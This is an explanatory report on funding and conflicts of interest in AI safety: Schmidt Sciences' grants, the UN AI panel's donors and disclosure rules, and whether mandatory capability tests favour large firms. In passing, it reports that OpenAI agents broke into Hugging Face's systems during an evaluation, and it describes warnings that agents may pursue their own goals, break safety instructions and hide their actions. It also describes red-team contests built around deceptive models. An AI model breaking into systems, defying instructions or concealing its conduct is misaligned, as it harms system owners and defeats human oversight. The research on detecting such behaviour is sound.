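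Schmidt Sciences partly kept its promise to fund ethics and governance separately. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists the economist David Autor, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the philosopher John Tasioulas and the political scientist Baobao Zhang as fellows of its AI2050 programme. UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* reports that Danks, one of six senior fellows in 2026, will study how AI could reshape human values. In November 2025, Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced more than $18 million for 28 AI2050 fellows, a larger sum than the first safety round. But AI2050 exists to help AI bring great benefits by 2050 rather than to study how to regulate AI companies, and its fellows also include people who build AI for science and medicine.

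Security limits are a good reason to keep some biological tests out of an open competition. Most universities cannot provide staff with security clearances, and a foundation should not send pathogens to a team it chose from a written proposal. But these limits do not explain why the 2024 draft excluded cybersecurity, which Kang could study with ordinary computers, and they are irrelevant to policy research.

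Much of the rest seems to reflect the judgement of scientists who strongly prefer basic research. They considered red teaming to be engineering and thought formal verification was unpromising. They then funded good proposals that broke their rules, and rewrote the rules within months. If the list had been designed to protect Schmidt's portfolio, it would presumably have been more stable.

Policy is the only exclusion that has never changed, and it is also the most convenient one for an investor in AI companies. The tax rules on lobbying may be part of the reason, since the FAQ's example of out-of-scope work is research that advocates "specific policy or legislation". But the agenda excludes "policy and AI governance" as a whole. That would rule out even studies that endorse no legislation, such as one on how well companies keep their safety promises or who should pay when an AI system causes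 harm. The joint call with Google DeepMind, which Schmidt Sciences runs partly through the same programme, has a similar exclusion.

Schmidt does pay for policy work on a larger scale, through the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he chairs and which favours AI adoption. University researchers with different ideas about regulation can apply to AI2050 but not to the safety programme. The staff may have excluded policy only because they are scientists and wanted to fund science. Even so, the Schmidt money for policy goes disproportionately to a group he controls.

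One item in the 2026 agenda comes close to the missing subject. The staff asked how to design evaluations when developers know more about their models than the evaluators do, and when a developer has a reason to reveal what its model can do. A researcher could use a grant on that question to study how companies might hide their models' dangerous abilities, as long as the study was technical.

### Critics of AI companies among the grantees

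Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is the best-known sceptic in the first round. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that cannot do what their sellers claim, and Schmidt Sciences mentioned it when announcing his award. He also worked on the agent reliability research, which was published a year after the award and whose findings are unhelpful to anyone selling agents. It is unclear whether the Schmidt grant paid for that research.

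Narayanan's views would not alarm every investor, however, because he is sceptical of predictions of imminent superintelligence and of strict controls based on them. Yoshua Bengio is a more threatening critic, since he signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Stuart Russell, an AI2050 fellow, also signed it. The first round apparently funded Bengio's early work on a cautious "Scientist AI", which his nonprofit LawZero later pursued with money from the Alignment Project.

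The staff did not exclude people for criticising the industry. The same round funded Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, while OpenAI was giving grantees access to its models. The staff therefore chose a broad range of people, but all of them had to propose technical projects. Narayanan could test how reliable an agent is, but he would have needed another funder to investigate how a company had advertised it.

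### Schmidt's stake in an interpretability company

Most of the programme's research would help or hurt many AI companies at once. Interpretability is different because Schmidt has invested in Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that specialises in tools for examining and changing what happens inside a model. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names him among the investors in a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported the deal on 5 February. The size of his stake is not public. He also has a small indirect interest through Anthropic, which Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists as an investor in the previous round.

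By late March, universities were circulating a new Schmidt Sciences call for research on interpretability. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) describes it as a pilot on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour by AI models. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million for research on detecting deception, steering models towards the truth, and applying those methods. If the pilot goes well, Schmidt Sciences may put much more money into the field.

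Goodfire could use the published methods to improve its tools and could hire people trained through the grants. It could also benefit if a successful pilot made interpretability look like a better business. Its competitors could use the same research, which limits the advantage. The programme supports academics and nonprofits, so the money does not go directly to Goodfire, which Schmidt partly owns.

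The pilot's design also guards well against flattering results. Schmidt Sciences plans a contest in which red teams build deceptive models and blue teams try to detect the deception without knowing what to look for. Many interpretability tools could fail such a test, and a public failure would hurt Goodfire. A funder who only wanted to promote the field could have asked for demonstrations instead.

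There is also no evidence that the investment led to the call. The first round, a year before the Goodfire deal, included a project that used interpretability, and many safety researchers with no shares in the company think the subject is important. Still, Schmidt bought part of an interpretability company within weeks of his charity's call for interpretability research, and applicants and reviewers deserve to know that. His full holdings are private, so he may also own parts of other companies that sell testing or safety tools.

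The safety programme's agendas, calls and FAQ contain no conflict-of-interest rule for its staff, its reviewers or Schmidt. Schmidt Sciences may well have an internal policy, as most large grant-makers do, but applicants cannot use it to judge whether a rejection was fair. Schmidt Sciences could publish its reviewers' ties to applicants, as Open Philanthropy did for its staff in 2015. It could also state whether Schmidt sees or approves the awards, and list his investments in the relevant field at the end of each call.

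## Donors and disclosure at the United Nations AI panel

Schmidt Sciences is a private organisation, so it can largely decide which conflicts of interest to make public. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has less freedom, because the UN General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 required members to disclose their conflicts and called for donations to be public. A year later, after an investigation, a newspaper accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed AI companies.

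The panel's job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It can't regulate anyone, and its annual reports are not supposed to recommend policies, so its influence depends on whether governments trust its account of the evidence.

### The 40 members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. According to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then recommended 40 candidates.

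The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States voted against because it thought the UN was exceeding its mandate. The conflict-of-interest objection came from Ukraine, which abstained. Its representative said that Russia's nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

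Most of the panel's members are academics, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. None of the biographies mentions a job at Anthropic or OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, questions whether the panel can be independent of big technology companies when four members work for them.

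The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter design, an expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government. That would have excluded the four company employees and perhaps several academics who have founded AI businesses. The panel would have been easier to trust but would have known less about how companies build and test their models.

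In March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also founded LawZero, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### The first report and the OpenAI brief

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, from the science of AI to child safety. The members had worked on the report for about three months.

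The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes large potential benefits of AI, especially in science and medicine. But it warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, which may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It adds that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could undermine democratic accountability.

The panel's first brief, on 21 September, was about OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face during an evaluation that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributes the break-in to the neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

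In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel's July report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to harms from existing systems. They point out that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

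### Who paid for it

The General Assembly told the UN to support the panel "within existing resources", so the panel needed donations. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) invites them from governments, foundations and the private sector, so an AI company could have contributed.

The July report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The fund is part of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, which owns Anthropic shares. According to the report, without these contributions the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

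Tucker and colleagues note that the panel published no amounts or conditions, and did not distinguish money from in-kind help. These details matter because a donor who buys a few plane tickets has much less leverage than one who covers half the budget. The resolution calls for contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", which a list of names hardly achieves. Tech Policy Press, which published this criticism, has received grants from Omidyar Network, as its editors disclosed.

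The three donor governments have interests too. Four of the 40 members come from these countries, and one of them, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs a committee that advises the Japanese cabinet on AI strategy. Spain helped lead the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first in-person meeting. All members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but the promise does not address the influence of gratitude or the hope of another donation.

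There is no sign that Omidyar's money softened the report. The report warns about power in the hands of a few AI companies, and a donor who wanted to protect Anthropic's share price would not have asked for that. Omidyar Network publicly gives much the same warning, so its money could have encouraged the passage, but developing countries had their own reasons to want it.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies helped review candidates for the panel, now coordinates the panel's secretariat, and provides the staff who raise the money. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted this office to provide the secretariat. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN has to approve the findings. The staff who help with drafting also answer to the panel on content. Tucker and colleagues would go further and formally separate the secretariat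 from the scientific work.

### What members have to disclose

The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and to keep doing so if they join the panel.

A June 2025 draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived conflicts". The final version made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives. A member who owned AI shares but felt sure that the shares had no effect could therefore read the final version as not requiring disclosure. According to the UN's FAQ, however, members must disclose any interest that could create a conflict.

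The resolution does not say who should review the disclosures, what should happen when someone finds a conflict, or whether the public may see any of this. According to the United Nations, Guterres said at the panel's first meeting that the panel's independence was grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards. Four months later, Tucker and colleagues could find no published declarations from individual members.

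Kahl writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, in which a member stays out of a discussion or decision. Outsiders do not know how many members have such an arrangement or which subjects it covers.

Oweke's account of the negotiations helps explain the gaps. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and they settled on a vague resolution. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have an assembly of governments that sets procedural rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The AI panel has no such assembly, so keeping governments at a distance also left it without the body that usually writes these rules. Britain urged the panel's members to agree on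 working procedures themselves and publish them.

### The climate panel's rules

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approved its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. The current version, IPCC (2024), covers the panel's leaders, report authors, review editors and technical support staff.

Before starting work, each person fills in a form listing their jobs, consulting, research funding, patents and investments, including those held through a trust or holding company. They may leave out broadly diversified funds they do not control. They also list unpaid positions, such as a seat on the board of an advocacy group, and who pays for their travel. They have to report changes once a year.

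The IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee reviews the forms of candidates for senior posts. It consists of the elected members of the IPCC's executive committee and two people with legal expertise from other UN bodies. The leaders of the relevant working group review authors' forms first and can refer difficult cases to the committee. Reviewers may not consider their own cases.

If the AI panel had these rules and an employee of Google DeepMind applied to write a chapter comparing the safety of leading models, the form would reveal the applicant's salary from Google and any Google shares. The applicant could sell the shares but would presumably want to keep the job, so the reviewers might move the applicant to a chapter on healthcare. If no remedy worked, the reviewers could keep the applicant only in exceptional circumstances, where the applicant had something unique to contribute and the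 reviewers thought they could protect the report from the conflict. The committee would then have to publicly disclose the conflict and its reasons for keeping the applicant.

That exception applies only to authors. Candidates for senior posts are ineligible for election if they have an unresolvable conflict of interest. A co-chair of the AI panel would therefore face the stricter rule.

The IPCC's policy also distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A conflict exists when someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. A strongly held opinion is a bias, which the IPCC tries to balance by choosing authors who disagree with one another. Bengio's belief that AI agents may escape human control would count as a bias under this policy, and the remedy would be to include members who doubt it.

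The IPCC's system has weaknesses too. Its conflict-of-interest forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the end of the relevant assessment cycle. Readers learn about a conflict only when the committee makes an exception, so they mostly have to trust the reviewers. The policy also covers people rather than donations to the IPCC, so if the AI panel adopted it unchanged, the public would still not know how much the Omidyar Network Fund gave.

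Some other bodies publish more than the AI panel does. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' individual disclosure forms in a searchable database. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reports how it has handled potential conflicts of interest, including two cases in which it did not select the nominees. The AI panel could publish a similar account even if it kept the forms confidential.

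### The Byline Times investigation

Four days after the panel's brief on OpenAI, the British newspaper Byline Times published its investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". The headline names the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic.

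The resolution told candidates to declare their conflicts, so the General Assembly evidently expected some to have them. The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts" would therefore not by itself be an admission that the panel's findings were biased. The stronger complaint is that readers of the July report could not see what the conflicts were.

Public records document some ties between the panel and investors in AI companies, including the Omidyar Network Fund's donation. Omidyar Network bought its Anthropic shares from FTX, so Anthropic received none of the money, but Omidyar Network still gains if the shares rise.

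Another tie runs through LawZero, of which Bengio is co-president. The Alignment Project awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months, according to a government answer in the House of Lords that Kahl describes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences all pay into that programme. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total, so its proportional share of the grant would be

697,756 × 5.6 ÷ 27 ≈ £145,000.

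This is only an illustration, because nobody has published which funder's money went to which project. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally.

Schmidt Sciences has also supported Bengio's research, and Eric Schmidt financed Anthropic by buying shares directly from the company. Of these examples, his is the clearest link between a funder of Anthropic and a leader of the panel.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. When asked in October 2026, the government said the board has no role in choosing grants, which removes the most obvious concern about LawZero's award. It did not say which interests the advisers had declared, or whether anyone had stood aside. The programme published its first call for applications on the day it announced the board, and it is unclear whether the advisers had helped to shape that call.

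The September brief is strong evidence that this money did not make Bengio lenient. It criticises OpenAI, and its warning about current training methods would apply to Anthropic and other developers too. If the brief favours anyone, it is more likely to be LawZero, whose work on less agentic AI could attract more money if governments came to fear agents with goals of their own. However, Bengio was already calling for a pause in AI development in 2023, before he founded LawZero, so its funding can't have produced his opinions.

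### Donors, institutes and personal holdings

"Ties to funders" can mean several different things, and a safeguard that works for one may be useless for another.

| Tie | Example | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with AI shares gives money to the panel | Omidyar Network Fund | Publish amounts and conditions, and pool the donations so that no donor pays for a particular report |
| An AI company or its investor funds a member's institute | The Alignment Project's grant to LawZero | The member declares the grant and stays out of decisions on text about that funder |
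| A member works for an AI company | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce employees | The member stays out of text about the employer and its close partners or rivals |
| A member owns AI shares | Nothing published for the current panel | The member sells the shares or stays out of the relevant work |

A donation to the panel supports all 40 members, so recusing individual members would not address it. Selling shares would not remove the conflict of interest for a researcher whose laboratory depends on a company's grants. Pooling donations would protect the panel from a demanding donor, but would not address a member's large private portfolio.

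The OpenAI brief shows why employment needs its own rule. Microsoft, which employs one panel member, owns a large part of OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with OpenAI. It is unclear whether the members from these companies helped write the brief. The General Assembly allowed up to two members from the same organisation, so a future panel could include more company employees than this one.

The panel has published nothing about its members' own shareholdings. Jaan Tallinn's membership of its predecessor, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, is a clear example of why they matter. Guterres convened that body in 2023. Virginia Dignum, one of the researchers who now want the panel's members to publish their interests, also sat on it. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, led to the creation of the current panel.

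Tallinn, a member of the UN advisory body, had led Anthropic's first large funding round two years before the body began. It is unclear whether he declared his Anthropic shares to the UN. The body's proposal for a scientific panel would hardly have changed their value, but it also advised governments on how to oversee AI companies, and readers of that advice should have been able to see that he had invested in one.

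## Could mandatory dangerous-capability tests protect large AI firms?

Some critics of AI safety donors worry that investors in the leading AI companies would welcome strict rules. The more common worry is that an adviser who owns AI shares, as Jaan Tallinn did when he advised the UN, will go easy on the industry.

This is the entrenchment argument, and it runs as follows:

1. People who own shares in frontier developers pay for tests of extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons.
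2. Legislators come to see these tests as normal and require developers to run them.
3. Running the tests costs roughly the same for a company of any size.
4. That cost takes a bigger share of a small company's budget, so some rivals give up or never start.
5. The leading companies face less competition, and their shares become more valuable.

Mandatory tests could protect large AI firms even if nobody plans it. Schmidt and Tallinn pay for such tests, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that deal with testing. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much the tests cost and who has to pay. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) repeats the point that compliance costs can "reinforce concentration". It also describes an advantage large developers already have, which is that customers who build their software around one company's model find it expensive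 to switch.

### What the tests cost

Suppose a required evaluation costs $2 million. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is

2 million ÷ 50 billion = 0.004% of revenue.

For a developer with $50 million, it is

2 million ÷ 50 million = 4% of revenue.

Relative to its size, the small company bears 1,000 times the burden that the large one does, as it would with any fixed cost. But this difference is harmless if the cost is low enough.

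Published testing costs vary widely. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times to check for consistent results would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. These benchmarks cover general skills such as coding rather than dangerous capabilities. For biological risks, SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of running it at a fraction of that. An uplift study with enough participants to give a clear answer costs millions.

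In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped allocate Tallinn's money in 2024, estimated the cost of a much fuller testing programme. He put the yearly budgets of two testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work itself.

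| Cost | Share of $50 billion in revenue | Share of $50 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $36,000 (nine general benchmarks, eight runs) | 0.00007% | 0.07% |
| $2 million (assumed above) | 0.004% | 4% |
| $25 million (Alexander's estimate) | 0.05% | 50% |

A testing bill of $36,000 would not drive any company out of the market, but one of $25 million would ruin the smaller company. A start-up with one model would presumably not need to do everything METR and Apollo do, so $25 million is probably far too high an estimate of its costs.

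Alexander concluded that testing is cheap, since $25 million is at most a thousandth of what he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People who work at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that the estimate holds only if testing stays separate from the rest of a company's work. Both were discussing whether rules would slow the leading American companies, and a leader's training budget is little help in judging how testing would affect a company with a hundredth of the money.

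The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) is an older estimate that covers models of different sizes. It recommended stricter rules and put compliance costs at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, which it called negligible. The top of that range is 19 times the bottom and presumably applies to the cheaper models. If so, even supporters of strict rules found that compliance takes a larger share of investment for cheaper models, as critics say, though the shares are small. The analysis came out before legislators settled the Act's final text, and AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* warns that compliance estimates in general are "notoriously unreliable".

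Comparing evaluation costs with revenue can exaggerate the burden on a start-up. The 2026 article on evaluation costs puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. A company with $50 million in revenue would need investors' money to build one, and a $2 million evaluation would add 2% to 4% to the training cost.

Some testing costs also fall with the price of the model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that one cybersecurity benchmark cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but less than $2 on DeepSeek-R1, a much cheaper Chinese model. The costs of lawyers, specialist staff and studies with human participants stay nearly fixed.

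### Who has to test

The laws treat developers differently. Each sets a compute threshold, and its duties apply to models trained with more computation than that.

The EU AI Act sets two thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, regardless of the company's revenue. A model that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train generally counts as "general-purpose" if it can produce language, images or video, and its provider has to document it. By July 2025 at least 201 models had passed that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The testing duties start at 10²⁵ operations, where the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents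 and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a provider can argue that a larger one is not dangerous enough to count.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, bases developers' duties on revenue as well as computing power. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release summaries of the results.

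SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. It requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but apparently doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's compute and revenue thresholds and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

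Applying these thresholds changes the example considerably. The table assumes that a company covered by testing or risk-assessment duties spends $2 million meeting them.

| Revenue | Training computation | Cost under the EU law | Cost under the two state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | None, unless the Commission designates the model | None |
| $50 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% of revenue | None |
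| $490 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.41% | Basic reports only |
| $510 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| $50 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The original arithmetic therefore describes Europe fairly well, but it is wrong about California and New York, where the company with $50 million in revenue would not have to pay for testing. The state laws would burden companies that have just passed $500 million in revenue the most. If compliance cost such a company $25 million, it would take 4.9% of its revenue, and a company close to the threshold might put off some sales until January to stay below it.

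A start-up's owners can also affect whether it is exempt. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that "affiliates" could include major investors. Under the law, only people and companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it count as affiliates. Schmidt's 1% stake in Anthropic would not make him an affiliate, but a small laboratory controlled by a technology giant would probably lose its exemption.

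Two smaller provisions could favour the leading companies. SB 53's fines are at most $1 million per violation, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*. A company with $50 billion in revenue would barely notice that amount. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of its oversight office, while California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Each company pays a "pro rata" share, but the clause does not specify whether that depends on revenue. If every company paid the same amount, the charge would be a fixed cost.

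The thresholds may also cover more companies over time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that advances in computing could bring more models above 10²⁶ operations, and that a state department must review the definitions every year. California's legislators wrote that smaller companies' models might in the future pose catastrophic risks that require new legislation. A critic could reasonably fear that the exemption for small companies is temporary.

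### Downloadable and adapted models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so a company such as Mistral has the same testing duties as Anthropic for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under SB 53, releasing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the definition includes letting others modify or copy the model. However, SB 53's revenue threshold exempts smaller open-weight developers from the heaviest duties.

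Most companies that adapt someone else's model are unlikely to be covered by these rules. In the EU, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. California defines a frontier developer as one that has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, so on the natural reading a company that makes modest changes to a large model is exempt.

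New York originally planned to cover distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed this provision. A small company can therefore distil a frontier model and avoid the law if its own training stays below the threshold. This is better for competition than for safety, because the smaller model may inherit some of the larger model's dangerous knowledge.

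### Standards, secrets and time

Rules can favour large companies even when the tests are cheap. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and the leading developers write such practices down through their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside testers. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice can discuss it in a taskforce that the EU's AI Office chairs, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. Developers know things a regulator needs to know, but they also have a reason to define good practice as what they already do. The EU lets a company comply in other ways, but the company must then persuade the Commission that its method is adequate, which probably requires lawyers.

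Large AI firms may also have an advantage in obtaining sensitive test material. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark made from serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so $2 million, the figure in the example, would buy only 20 to 40. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. A company with a weaker model would have to buy them, so the leading developers may produce their own test material for much less money.

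Testing also takes time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during those four weeks, while a start-up waiting for results on its first product may have no income. But the leader has more to lose if a delay lets competitors catch up, and leaders act as if time is short. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

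Studies with human participants take much longer. A researcher who helped run a 2025 trial on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work wrote in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that such studies often do not fit commercial release cycles. GovAI's version of the post, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, says the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, rather than cost. A legal duty to run such trials would therefore favour companies that had already hired those people.

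A shortage of approved testers would be the most effective barrier. If a law required every developer to pass an outside audit and only a few organisations could do one, the leading developers could book them months ahead. The three laws largely avoid this problem by not requiring such audits. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous outside checks with "deep, secure access to non-public information", and a small developer might struggle to provide that access safely.

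Auditors may also have conflicts of interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes private bodies to oversee developers, predicts that some of their staff will come from the industry and may have a financial interest in it. It suggests remedies such as requiring staff to sell their shares and limiting the proportion who have industry experience.

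### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The AI laws are too new to have produced good evidence about their effect on competition. The best comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It restricted how companies handle personal data, and many people predicted that it would help Google and Facebook.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. They chose more than 27,000 sites from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018 they visited each site repeatedly, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors' systems the browser contacted. This let them see which vendors each site had dropped.

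| Measure | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Links between websites and vendors | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Links to advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Websites mostly kept the biggest vendors and dropped smaller ones. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Within about seven months, that increase had disappeared everywhere except in advertising. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same main results.

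*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. The same team (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues) reports that most vendors lost market share while Google gained. Their data came from visits by an American user, so the team observed changes that websites made even for people the law did not protect.

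This is evidence that a rule can strengthen large firms, but it has limits. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so they could not tell whether the remaining vendors used their position to charge more. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and the recovery may have happened partly because websites learned they could ignore the law. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last longer. Websites had also been adding vendors for years, which makes the law's long-term effect hard to isolate.

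The mechanism also differed from the one in the entrenchment argument. Customers chose vendors that seemed better or legally safer, regardless of the vendors' compliance costs. Something similar could happen in AI even if small developers are exempt. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one with published risk assessments from a company it has heard of. The exemption would save the small developer money but leave it with less safety documentation to show the hospital.

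A more concentrated market also doesn't necessarily bring its largest firms higher profits. In AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*, Johnson said, "I wouldn't say Google and Facebook are wearing party hats". Their position improved relative to their rivals', but they also lost business. An investor in Anthropic could likewise see the company's market share rise after a new testing law while its shares lost value.

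### How well does the argument hold up?

The strongest objection to the claim that mandatory tests protect large firms is that testing is a minor barrier compared with training. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, attributes the industry's concentration to features such as training costs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a developer with enough resources to need scrutiny can also afford to comply. If a company has to raise $100 million to train a model, another $2 million for testing is unlikely to be decisive. This objection is weaker for companies just above the EU's threshold, because the cost of computation keeps falling but the cost of hiring experts in biological weapons does not.

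Supporters of the state laws can also argue that the strictest duties apply first to the leading companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A challenger in California can therefore grow to $500 million in revenue before it has to publish a risk plan, while its largest competitors must publish theirs now.

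However, California's legislators also found that the major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily. These companies would do much of this testing anyway, so the law adds less to their costs than the table suggests. A company that reaches $500 million without a testing team has to build one. If the state laws protect the leaders, they probably protect them from these mid-sized challengers rather than from tiny start-ups.

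Free tests weaken the argument further, and investor-donors pay for some of them. Once SecureBio has built a virology test, another developer may be able to use it without paying to design its own. Developers can also reuse evaluations from open repositories, such as the one that produced the estimates for GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. An investor who wanted to burden small rivals would do better to keep testing expensive. But free tests still cost money to run, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that benchmarking costs have stayed level or risen even though the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. Nobody should post the most dangerous biological questions online, so someone also has to decide which companies may use them.

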